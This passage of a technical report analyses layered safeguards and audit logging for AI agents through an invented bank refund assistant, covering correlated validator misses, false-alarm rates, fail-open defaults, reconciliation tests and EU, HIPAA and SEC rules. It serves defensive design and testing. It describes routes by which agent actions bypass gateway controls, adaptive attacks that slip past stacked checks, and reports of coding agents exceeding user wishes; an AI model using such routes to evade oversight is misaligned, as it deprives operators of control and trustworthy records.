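These rates also count an escalation to a person as a catch, although the study included no human reviewers. One judge's miss rate was 1.4% on that basis and 9.8% when an escalation counted as a miss. The 9.8% rate is the relevant one if the bank's clerks approve every request escalated to them.

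Improving one layer does not always improve the combination, so comparing rule sets by their own miss rates can mislead an operator. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

### Why checks fail together

Validator models often learn from similar text, so an unusual phrasing may be unfamiliar to all of them. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that a cascade cannot correct an error its stages share. Checks also fail together when they read the same input. If the bank's software removes a telling detail while cleaning a message, every later check misses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu written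 in Latin letters, which an input filter and an output filter may both be unable to read.

Some cases are hard for any checker, so even separately built checks will tend to miss them. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra overlap, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts escalations. That range is too wide to show how much of the overlap different training could remove.

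Attackers who adapt also make the layers' misses overlap more. Someone who keeps trying until a request gets through ends up with requests that both layers miss, so a miss rate measured on a fixed test set no longer applies. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against adaptive attackers. In every comparison precise enough to judge, the combined miss rate was higher than the rate calculated from the safeguards' separate results. Yang's test had no such attacker, so the rules may not stay nearly independent once someone studies them.

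When each layer is good, a rare shared fault can matter more than either layer's own errors. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes this point about protective systems at the Large Hadron Collider. In an invented example, two independent layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, so 0.01% get past both. If a fault that disables both layers affects another 0.1% of requests, the total rises to about 0.11%, and the shared fault causes about 91% of it. Improving either layer would then barely reduce the total. At the bank, a fault in the login system could disable both layers, because both rely on it to identify the customer.

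Designers can reduce the overlap by giving each layer different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. The second check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations, so text planted in a file cannot influence it directly. Anthropic argues that getting past both checks is much harder than getting past either one alone, but it doesn't publish a joint miss rate. The activation probes described earlier complement external classifiers for a similar reason.

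### Why a spending limit fails differently

A fraud validator checks a customer's wording, while the daily limit depends only on amounts. Suppose the bank receives 100 harmful refund requests. Half exceed the limit but read like ordinary requests, and the other half stay within it but are based on a false story.

| Kind of request | Number | Missed by the validator | Missed by the limit | Missed by both |
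|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, ordinary wording | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Within the limit, false story | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **50** | **10** |

Only 10 requests get past both layers. If the layers missed requests independently, multiplying their overall miss rates would give 27.5. The actual number is lower because each layer catches requests that the other usually misses.

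That advantage depends on the mix of requests. If all 100 requests were false stories within the limit, the limit would stop none of them, and the combined miss rate would be the validator's 20%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring overlap separately for each kind of fault, because two checks can be independent on one kind and correlated on another.

For some kinds of misuse, only one layer has any effect. In the insurance assistant simulated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, every unauthorised request for a document gets past the model and both text filters, and a permission check on the document then stops 98% of them. The detection rates are assumptions, but they reflect the earlier point that a request's wording alone does not show who has permission.

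The limit also caps the loss from a miss, which a miss rate does not measure. A false story that gets past both layers costs the bank at most 500 euros per refund and 1,000 euros per customer per day.

Rules of this kind have less direct evidence behind them than text patterns do. Yang's rules matched the text of an action, and the study did not test permissions or running totals. The main reason to expect the bank's limit to fail independently of a validator is that the two use different facts.

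### How false blocks add up

If either layer can block a request, fewer harmful requests get through but more harmless ones are blocked. Suppose each check wrongly blocks a share f of harmless requests. The share of harmless sessions with at least one false block after n requests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 40 requests, this is 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%.

The formula assumes that false blocks are independent, which they often are not. A customer whose dispute involves a shop with an alarming name might trigger the filter with every message, while most customers never trigger it. In the extreme case, all the false blocks would fall in the same 0.1% of sessions.

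Correlated misses therefore weaken the bank's protection, while correlated false blocks interrupt fewer customers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, both fail 1.67% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.33%.

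Predictions from separate tests can also be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated from tests of individual safeguards that their full set of seven would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Either rate would be too high for a real service. One likely reason for the gap is that some safeguards change the prompt, which affects how the others respond.

An operator can instead block only when both checks flag a request. This reduces false blocks but lets more harmful requests through. Suppose the checks that miss 10% and 20% have false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, and all their errors are independent:

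| Rule for combining the checks | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either flags | 2% | 2.98% |
| Block only if both flag | 28% | 0.02% |

Anthropic uses the second rule in the cascade that checks its coding agent's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

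In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A decision point that looks up a stored approval for the exact action would not make that mistake. This is a good reason to put one after a cascade, which on its own misses more than its first stage does.

How much a false block matters depends on what happens next. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would produce at least one false block in about 15% of harmless sessions with 40 checked actions. Anthropic returns each refusal to the agent, which can try a safer approach, and stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A false block therefore usually means one retry. The bank could send a suspicious refund to a clerk and let the customer continue with other questions.

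### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A check detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of its 1,090 alarms are right. This share is the check's precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the harmful share of requests, d is the share of them that the check detects, and f is its false-positive rate.

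Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, reports a precision of 22.7% when 1% of tool calls are attacks. Ge calculated this figure by applying the formula above to error rates measured on synthetic data with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls. An early section attributes the result to the best local model, but the results table attributes it to OpenAI's cloud model GPT-4o-mini, judging calls in Chinese. GPT-4o-mini also generated the test data, which may have made its judgements look better.

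*StepShield* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a test set in which an agent misbehaves in 8.1% of cases. The table compares these figures with the bank's.

| Check | Harmful share | Detected | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's check (invented) | 0.01% | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| Ge: GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 1% | 93.0% | 3.2% | 22.7% |
| Ge: GPT-4o-mini, English | 1% | 95.4% | 12.3% | 7.3% |
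| Ge: best two-stage cascade, Chinese | 1% | 91.9% | 1.9% | 32.8% |
| *StepShield*: model judge | 8.1% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| *StepShield*: pattern-based guard | 8.1% | 86% | 78% | 8.9% |

Ge's judge has a higher precision than the bank's check only because attacks are a hundred times as common in the requests it screens. The judge's precision would fall to about 0.3% on the bank's traffic, and the bank's check would have a precision of 90% at Ge's attack rate. The pattern-based guard in *StepShield* is nearly useless, since a case it flags is hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

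Published test results usually don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In their own tests, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% at an attack rate of 2%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. When they changed the mix of harmless sessions but kept the attack rate at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

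A second check can help separate correct alarms from false ones. Suppose the bank's first check flagged 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the second check flags 80% of those 90 and 2% of those 1,000. That leaves 72 correct alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 78%, but the system now detects only 72 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 90. If the second check makes many of the same mistakes as the first and flags 20% of the 1,000 harmless requests, there are 200 false alarms and the precision is only 26%.

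The daily limit avoids the problem in one sense. If the total is correct, every refund it denies would take the customer above 1,000 euros for the day, however rare fraud is. But many of those customers will be honest, such as someone with three genuine disputes on one day, and the bank accepts this when it sets the limit.

False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Reviewing 1,090 alarms at five minutes each would take about 91 hours, and so many alarms can make reviewers careless. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and that people who approve so many eventually stop paying close attention.

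### What a record adds after the first loss

Although an audit event cannot stop the refund it records, it can help the bank discover abuse sooner and prevent later losses if somebody examines the events and fixes the weakness that allowed the abuse.

Suppose a group makes 10 fraudulent refund requests a day. With a combined miss rate of 6%, an average of 0.6 succeed each day. The bank will have paid an average of 18 fraudulent refunds if it discovers and stops the fraud after 30 days, or 1.2 if it does so after two days.

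| Combined miss rate | Successful abuses per day | Total if found after 30 days | Total if found after 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (one check alone) | 1.0 | 30 | 2 |
| 6% (second check, correlated misses) | 0.6 | 18 | 1.2 |
| 2% (second check, independent misses) | 0.2 | 6 | 0.4 |

In this example, finding the fraud sooner reduces the bank's losses more than making the checks independent. Finding it after two days instead of 30 cuts losses to one fifteenth, while reducing the miss rate from 6% to 2% cuts them to one third. The two effects multiply, so making both improvements cuts losses to one forty-fifth.

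Evidence from ordinary fraud is consistent with this but does not prove it. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. A typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median loss was 40,000 dollars for frauds found within six months and 1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Organisations that monitored their data, had managers review records or ran surprise audits lost roughly half as much as those without these controls and found frauds in about half the time. But organisations with these controls may differ in other ways, and the longest frauds may have been larger from the start. None of these figures measures the effect of logs from AI systems.

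The gain disappears if nobody reads the log. The bank would learn of the fraud when a customer complained or the accounts failed to balance, perhaps after the same 30 days. The logged events would still help an investigator work out what had happened, but the bank would already have lost the 18 refunds. In the ACFE data, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, so the bank should also give customers and staff an easy way to report a suspicious refund.

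Faster discovery also helps little when a single loss is irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a severity scale from 0, for a local change that the user can fully reverse, to 10, for harm such as leaking a company's entire source code. For harm at the top of that scale, the important figure is the chance that even one attempt succeeds. If 10 attempts a day each have an independent 6% chance of succeeding, there is a 71% chance of at least one success within two days. With a 2% chance per attempt, it is still 33%. If the bank's assistant had a tool that could export the whole customer database, discovering an export quickly would still be too late to protect the customers, so the bank would do better not to give it that tool.

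## How can an operator tell whether the combination works?

A layer's miss rate describes only the requests that the layer receives. If the bank's assistant can pay a refund by a route that goes through neither layer, both will miss that refund, however low their miss rates are. The bank therefore has to find out which actions reach each layer before it tests how the layer handles them.

### Which actions reach a control

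Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure this coverage across 15 routes. The most familiar route is a tool call sent over the network to a server, but the agent's software can also write a file itself, start another program, open its own network connection or pass work to another agent. They compare these routes with eight designs, ranging from no control, through gateways and checks inside the agent's software, to a control in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs go through it to reach files and the network.

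An operator should check whether its agent can use any of the five routes that, by their analysis, bypass every control above the kernel:

- operations that the agent's software performs directly, outside the step where it hands out tool calls;
- requests that go through another program on the same machine;
- jobs that the agent gives to a scheduler to run later;
- programs that keep running after the call that started them has ended;
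- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent's software.

Combining several of the higher controls doesn't help with these routes, because none of those controls receives the action. Gateways alone therefore cannot provide complete mediation.

To test the analysis, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions and compared each control's own decision records with what a separate sensor recorded in the kernel. They classed each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network block, stopped the action. The actions used only four of the 15 routes, including only one of the five listed above, so the findings on the other 11 routes rest on analysis alone.

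The runs matched the analysis on the routes they used. When a gateway and the agent software's own permission check were used together, they checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect without any policy decision.

A control that covers more routes usually has less information about each action:

| Where the control sits | Routes it always checks, by analysis | What it can inspect |
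|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of network tool servers | 1 of 15 | Full content of each tool request |
| Gateway that also carries local tool calls | 3 of 15 | Full content of each tool request |
| Agent software's own permission check | 5 of 15 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 of 15 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The figure for the kernel is an upper limit. ActPlane, the kernel control in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions and none of the tool calls, because a product covers only the kernel events it was built to watch. An action counts as checked if it reached the control, even if the control then made the wrong decision.

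A kernel sensor at the bank could show that a program had contacted the payments system at 10:15, but not that it had asked for 450 euros, so the sensor could not enforce the daily limit. The bank could enforce the limit at the refund tool and use the sensor's records to find connections to the payments system that did not come from that tool. Giving the payment credentials only to the refund tool would be safer still, because those other connections could not then be used to make payments.

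A control can also receive an action but lack a fact that one of its rules needs. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested one governance product, built by Shaw, with enforcement points in four places. When a gateway did not pass on a call's destination, the decision point marked the rule on permitted destinations "not applicable" and allowed the call. The bank should therefore test every rule at each enforcement point where it applies, using a case that the rule must deny. It should check the filters too, since a gateway that screens chat messages may not screen uploaded files.

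### Five tests of the whole system

Once the bank knows which routes to watch, it can test both layers and the records together:

| Test | Measure | What a pass looks like | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the payments ledger with decision records | Refunds without a record, and records without a refund | An explanation for every difference | Bypassed controls, lost events |
| Send known cases | Share with the right outcome and exactly one correct event | All cases for fixed rules; agreed error rates for validators | Wrong rules, lost fields, missing events |
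| Replay old records | Share of old decisions reproduced; decisions that a new policy changes | All reproduced; every change intended | Missing facts, side effects of a new rule |
| Switch off a validator or the log store | Actions that ran without a required check or record | No refunds; a gap marker for every action allowed to continue | Unsafe defaults, silent failures |
| Ask an outsider to reconstruct an interaction | Share of questions answered correctly from a cited record | All questions that the bank expects its records to answer | Missing details or links |

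The bank should run the known cases and the switch-off test on a copy of the system or with test accounts, so that a failure does not move customers' money.

### Matching refunds with decision records

Suppose the payments ledger lists 10,000 refunds for one month, and 9,940 of them match exactly one "allow" record. That leaves 60 to explain. After an investigation, the bank might find:

| Explanation | Refunds | What the bank does |
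|---|---|---|
| The record arrived after the month's cut-off | 35 | Matches it with the late record |
| A clerk made the refund by hand | 14 | Gives clerks and the assistant separate accounts |
| A retry stored the wrong transaction number | 8 | Corrects the software |
| No record exists anywhere | 3 | Investigates a lost event or a bypass |
| **Total** | **60** | |

A match rate of 99.4% would be a poor threshold for passing, because the three refunds without a record could be the first sign of a way to bypass the decision point.

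The bank also has to look for records without refunds. Suppose the store holds 9,958 "allow" records for the month. Of the 18 that match no refund, eight have the wrong transaction number and ten belong to payments that failed. If the bank had compared only the totals, it would have found a difference of 42 and missed part of the problem. If 60 records had been unmatched instead of 18, the totals would have agreed.

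Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends this two-way comparison and gives an invented example. A mail gateway shows that an agent's account sent four external e-mails with attachments. The agent's log has valid signatures but lists only three. Nobody can tell who sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. The 14 refunds by clerks would cause the same problem if the bank had no other record of them.

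Zhao also extends the three audit verdicts described earlier from single actions to claims such as "the decision point approved every refund the assistant made". One refund by the assistant with no approval contradicts the claim, provided the approval log is complete for that period. Evidence supports the claim only if an independent record covers every refund and each one has an approval. If the store lost an hour of records and all three unexplained refunds fall in that hour, the claim is undecidable. The bank should then report the loss of records as a fault, but should not conclude that the assistant bypassed the control.

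The ledger is valuable because the assistant's software does not write it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a second log outside the software of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the agent's own record lacked tool calls that the model had made. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the software refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. Nobody had tampered with these records, and someone reading them would not have noticed the omissions.

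The bank should match refunds by an exact identifier and then compare the amount and the account. Matching by amount and date would confuse two 450-euro refunds to the same customer on the same day.

### Estimating actions that no log contains

Some actions have no complete ledger. If the assistant edits customers' contact details, for instance, a later edit overwrites an earlier one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose 900 edits appear both in the decision log and in the final state of the database, 60 appear only in the log and 30 only in the database. The estimated number missing from both is

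60 × 30 / 900 = 2

The log contains 900 of the 930 edits visible in the database, or about 97%. If it contains the same share of the edits that are no longer visible, its 960 entries come from a total of about 992 edits, two more than the 990 found in the log, the database or both.

Theodoro tested this on replayed agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that forward the logs. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs broke the test's rules, mostly on timing, and counting them as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300. Without the record of the final state, the interval from the two activity logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed entries from both.

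The estimate can also fail without warning. In a simulation, the logs lost entries a fifth more often for actions that the final state did not show, and the interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time. Its width barely changed, so an auditor would have had no reason to distrust it. The bank should use the method only where it has no full count and has checked that its logs do not fail together.

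### Sending known cases

The bank knows the right answer to each test case before sending it. A refund of 500 euros should pass the single-refund limit, and one of 500.01 euros should fail. For each case, the bank checks the decision, whether the tool ran, and whether exactly one event reached the store.

Guardscope uses one such case as a start-up check. Each run begins with an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. The bank could send a test refund of 501 euros after every software update, since the control may be running before it has loaded its rules.

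Unusual values deserve particular attention in testing. Shaw sent 180 prepared cases and 1,360 generated ones through the four enforcement points. On every case that an enforcement point could carry, its decision and record matched those of the reference version, except for five generated cases containing a whole number of about nine quadrillion or more. One enforcement point could not process numbers that large and never queried the decision point. When set to fail closed, it refused the call but left no decision record. When set to fail open, it let the call through, also without a decision record, and the only sign of the problem was an increase in a counter of missing decisions. The fault was in neither the policy nor the decision point, so testing only those two would not have revealed it.

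The bank should also compare the request in the event with the request it sent. When Shaw deliberately made the enforcement points drop the arguments of tool calls, the decision and the reasons for it stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, so only comparing the two requests revealed the loss. For example, if the bank's software dropped the merchant's name from refund calls, today's rules would still give the right decisions, but the fault would matter as soon as the bank added a rule about merchants.

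A passing test suite may still have gaps. Shaw made 149 small changes, one at a time, to the code at the enforcement points, and the prepared test cases detected 76 of them. Some of the other 73 did not affect behaviour, but the tests also missed the deletion of a field that records on whose authority a call is made. The product runs two policy engines and makes no decision when they disagree. Five changes to code that the engines share affected both in the same way, and only a comparison with expected answers written in advance revealed them.

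Validator models need many more test cases than fixed rules do, because testing has to estimate how often they make mistakes. A validator that catches every one of 100 harmful cases could still have a miss rate of 3%, and even after 300 cases without a miss, the rate could be 1%.

The bank cannot calculate the combined miss rate from the layers' separate miss rates, so it has to send each harmful case to both layers, even if the first would block it, and count the cases that both miss. Those cases also show where to improve.

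### Replaying old records

The bank first replays last month's requests, each under the policy version originally applied to it. If a replayed decision differs from the original, the record usually lacks something the original decision depended on, such as the daily total at that moment. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that an exact replay also needs the same thresholds, the same processing of evidence and the original time of evaluation.

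The bank can then run the requests through the proposed policy. If the policy lowers the fraud threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, the bank might find that, out of 12,000 decisions, 150 more refunds would go to a clerk and no decision would become more permissive. At five minutes each, these reviews would add 12.5 hours of work a month, which the bank can weigh before changing the live system.

Replaying each record separately can give the wrong answer when one decision affects the next. Suppose the bank considers raising the daily limit to 1,500 euros. A customer had already received 900 euros when the old policy refused two further requests for 450 euros each. Both records show a total of 900, so replaying them separately allows both requests. But allowing the first would have raised the total to 1,350, and the second would then have taken it to 1,800, above the new limit. The replay has to process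 the requests in order and recalculate the total each time.

Even a careful replay uses only the requests that customers made under the old policy. With a higher limit, some customers would ask for refunds they had not bothered to request before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this problem for policies that schedule agents' work, where a new policy can change what arrives later. It recommends two further stages before full use. In a *shadow* stage, the new policy evaluates live requests but its decisions have no effect, and in a *canary* stage it decides a small share of them. The bank could apply the new limit to 1% of customers and compare their requests with everyone else's.

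### Switching off a validator and the log store

A product may let a request continue even when a check cannot run. OpenAI says its Guardrails library does this by default and reports that the check was not triggered. A clean message produces the same report, so the bank's records would not show whether the check had run. Developers can choose a stricter mode that raises an error instead.

Defaults can differ within one product. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes a check for its model gateway that fails open, meaning that requests continue if the check does not respond, and logs the failure. According to LiteLLM, PromptGuard, another check for the same gateway, fails closed, so requests stop. With the guardrail from Fiddler, a monitoring company, requests stop by default if the service is unreachable but continue if a detector inside it times out. An operator who tested only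 by disconnecting the service would wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

The bank should therefore disconnect the fraud validator, then delay its answers, then make it return unreadable output. During each fault, the bank should submit a refund request, a question about the dispute deadline and a request to block a stolen card. The system should send the refund request to a clerk with the fraud score marked as missing. It should let the other two through and record that the score was missing.

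The bank then repeats the test with the log store switched off, when no refund should go through. Once the store is back on, the bank matches the test refunds with their records again to find any lost events. It should also check that an alarm reached someone during the outage.

Some faults produce no error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes a test that overrides a guardrail's verdict, so that the guardrail records "pass" for a request that breaks the policy. Searching the logs for errors would not find this, so the bank has to send a known harmful request during the fault and compare the recorded verdict with the correct one.

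### Asking an outsider to reconstruct an interaction

For the last test, the bank gives the stored records of one interaction to someone who did not build or run the system. That person must explain what the customer asked for, what the assistant proposed, which facts and rules determined each decision, who approved it and what the bank paid, citing the record that supports each answer. An interaction with a refusal, a retry and a clerk's approval is a better choice than a simple refund because it has more links that could be missing.

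Scoring only whether the answers are correct would be misleading. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models as investigators on 64 cases from simulated banking tasks. The agent had cited its sources by short labels such as "in-3", and one version of the record lacked the table that links each label to a document. In 28 cases, the right response was that the record did not show which document the agent had cited. Claude Sonnet named a source anyway in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those guesses were correct. A bank that counted correct answers would have concluded that the record was nearly complete. When the table was added, both models gave more answers that they could support.

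The bank should therefore accept "the record does not show this" as a correct answer when it is true, and treat it as a fault in the record if the question matters. The record is likely to omit what authorised the agent's actions. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) reconstructed three publicly reported incidents with coding agents and scored the evidence for each as 57.1% complete. The public reports identified the agent and what it had done, but not the policy or permissions that allowed it. The companies' private records may contain more.

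A reconstruction can succeed even when the record is false. Dai and colleagues found that three language models could identify the fault an agent had been working on, doing so in 74% to 91% of runs. The researchers then altered one entry in each of 115 records. By majority vote, human readers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. When the researchers compared records with a log kept outside the agent's software, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. So the bank should check the outsider's account against the payments ledger, even if every answer cites a record.

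## Why do high-stakes systems use both layers, and what do the rules require?

Running both layers costs the bank money every month, mostly for staff who review alarms, match records with the ledger and test the controls. The case for this spending is strong where an application can do serious, irreversible harm, and much weaker elsewhere.

### The argument in steps

Some harms are permanent. A fraudster can move a refund out of reach within minutes, and the bank cannot recall a list of transactions once an outsider has read it. The bank therefore has to stop such actions before they take effect.

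No preventive check catches everything, so the bank also needs a way to discover what got through. Staff can do this by comparing the audit events with the payments ledger and customers' complaints. The filters' logs are little help, because a filter that missed an attack has recorded it as harmless.

The bank may also have to give reasons when a customer challenges a refusal, or when a supervisor or a court asks who approved a payment. The decision record supplies a reason such as "over 1,000 euros per day", which the customer can check against their own account. A fraud score of 0.91 is a poor answer because it gives the customer no fact to dispute.

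| Need | Per-request layer | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent permanent harm | Blocks harmful text and planted instructions | Blocks actions that break a limit or lack permission |
| Discover what got through | Supplies scores and flags | Supplies events to compare with outside records |
| Explain a decision | Supplies evidence, seldom a reason | Supplies the facts, the rule and the approver |

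The need for prevention does not always justify two layers, because an operator can sometimes remove the dangerous tool altogether, which is easier and more reliable than guarding it. The need for discovery justifies recording audit events only if somebody reads them. There is little need for reasons when the application makes no decisions about people.

The argument for using both layers mostly fails for a chatbot that suggests recipes on a supermarket's website. The chatbot has no tools and no access to accounts, and the supermarket can correct a bad recipe. A filter for offensive or dangerous text is probably enough. Storing every conversation under a customer's name would leave the supermarket holding personal data that it doesn't need and that could be stolen.

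An application without tools can still be high-risk. A chatbot that talks to people in a mental-health crisis can do permanent harm with words alone. Its operator has no action, such as a payment, to hold back, so the per-request layer has to do most of the prevention, but the operator still needs to discover bad answers and explain them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places most of its technical duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), these fall into two groups. *Stand-alone* systems work in fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. *Embedded* systems are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has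 it developed and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

The bank's refund assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and it does not list handling payment disputes. If the bank let the assistant decide who may have an overdraft, that use would probably be high-risk.

Five articles apply directly to the two layers. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 lists exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that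 produced a match and the people who verified the result.

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It does not mention policy versions, reasons, hash chains or signatures. A provider might argue that a list of times and outputs is enough, but an auditor could not use such a list to check a rule like the bank's daily limit.

The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An enforcement point that holds an action until a clerk answers gives the clerk a practical way to intervene, but it cannot ensure that the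 clerk reads carefully.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is the closest the Act comes to requiring both layers. Where appropriate, a system must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. One kind is an input designed to make the model err, which describes a planted instruction quite well. Filters can prevent and detect some of these attacks, but an operator can hardly respond to or resolve one without records of what the system did. Article 15 also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

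Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. A longer period may be necessary for the system's purpose, and other law, especially on data protection, may set a different one. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation required by financial-services law. Logs kept for only six months would no longer exist when the customer in the earlier example complained about a refund after 14 months.

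Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A governance layer makes suspension easy because the operator can set one rule that denies every action. Deployers of the systems listed in Annex III must also tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them, and Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation.

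None of the five articles mentions a validator model, a decision point or a protected log store. They require results, and the operator chooses a design that achieves them. The high-risk rules date from a 2021 proposal, before language-model applications were common, and cover AI of every kind. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, including large language models.

### When these duties apply

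The five articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. The amendment's second recital, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

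*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, still uses the old date, stating that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

Systems in use before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The exemption may not last long for operators of language-model applications, because they often replace the underlying model and would have to judge each time whether the change is significant.

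### Older rules in US health care and securities trading

Hospitals in the United States have had a comparable logging duty for more than two decades under the Security Rule of the health-privacy law HIPAA (45 CFR 164.312(b)). HHS, the US health department, explains in its *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) that health organisations and their contractors must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health data. *Audit Controls* (2003), from the US military's health programme TRICARE, quotes the same requirement.

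The word "examine" means that a hospital cannot comply by collecting logs that nobody reads. TRICARE adds that a separate administrative rule requires organisations to review the records. The opening paragraph of the same section, eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, covers prevention by requiring technical controls on access to systems with health data. Both duties apply to an assistant that reads patients' files for a doctor, although nobody wrote them with one in mind.

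Securities trading is the closest precedent for the two layers. Trading programs place orders faster than anyone can check them, and a completed trade normally binds the firm. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. Paragraph (c)(1) requires controls that reject an order whose price or size is out of range, and controls that stop orders once their total would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The bank's two refund limits follow the same pattern. Under paragraph (d), the broker must generally control these checks, so it cannot rely on a customer's trading program alone to check the orders it places.

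Separate SEC rules cover the records. Rule 17a-3(a)(6) requires a note of every brokerage order, including orders never carried out, much as the bank should record refused refunds. Rule 17a-4(b) requires the broker to keep these notes for at least three years. Since a 2022 amendment, Rule 17a-4(f) has let brokers keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or in a system that logs every change and deletion with a time stamp.

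The SEC's 2013 case against the trading firm Knight Capital shows what can happen when prevention and review both fail. In August 2012, faulty software handling 212 customer orders sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened that day, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. A limit on total orders would still have capped the loss. The SEC found that the firm lacked adequate controls to block such orders, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

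| Rule | Closest part of the two layers | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Audit events and how long to keep them | AI systems in general |
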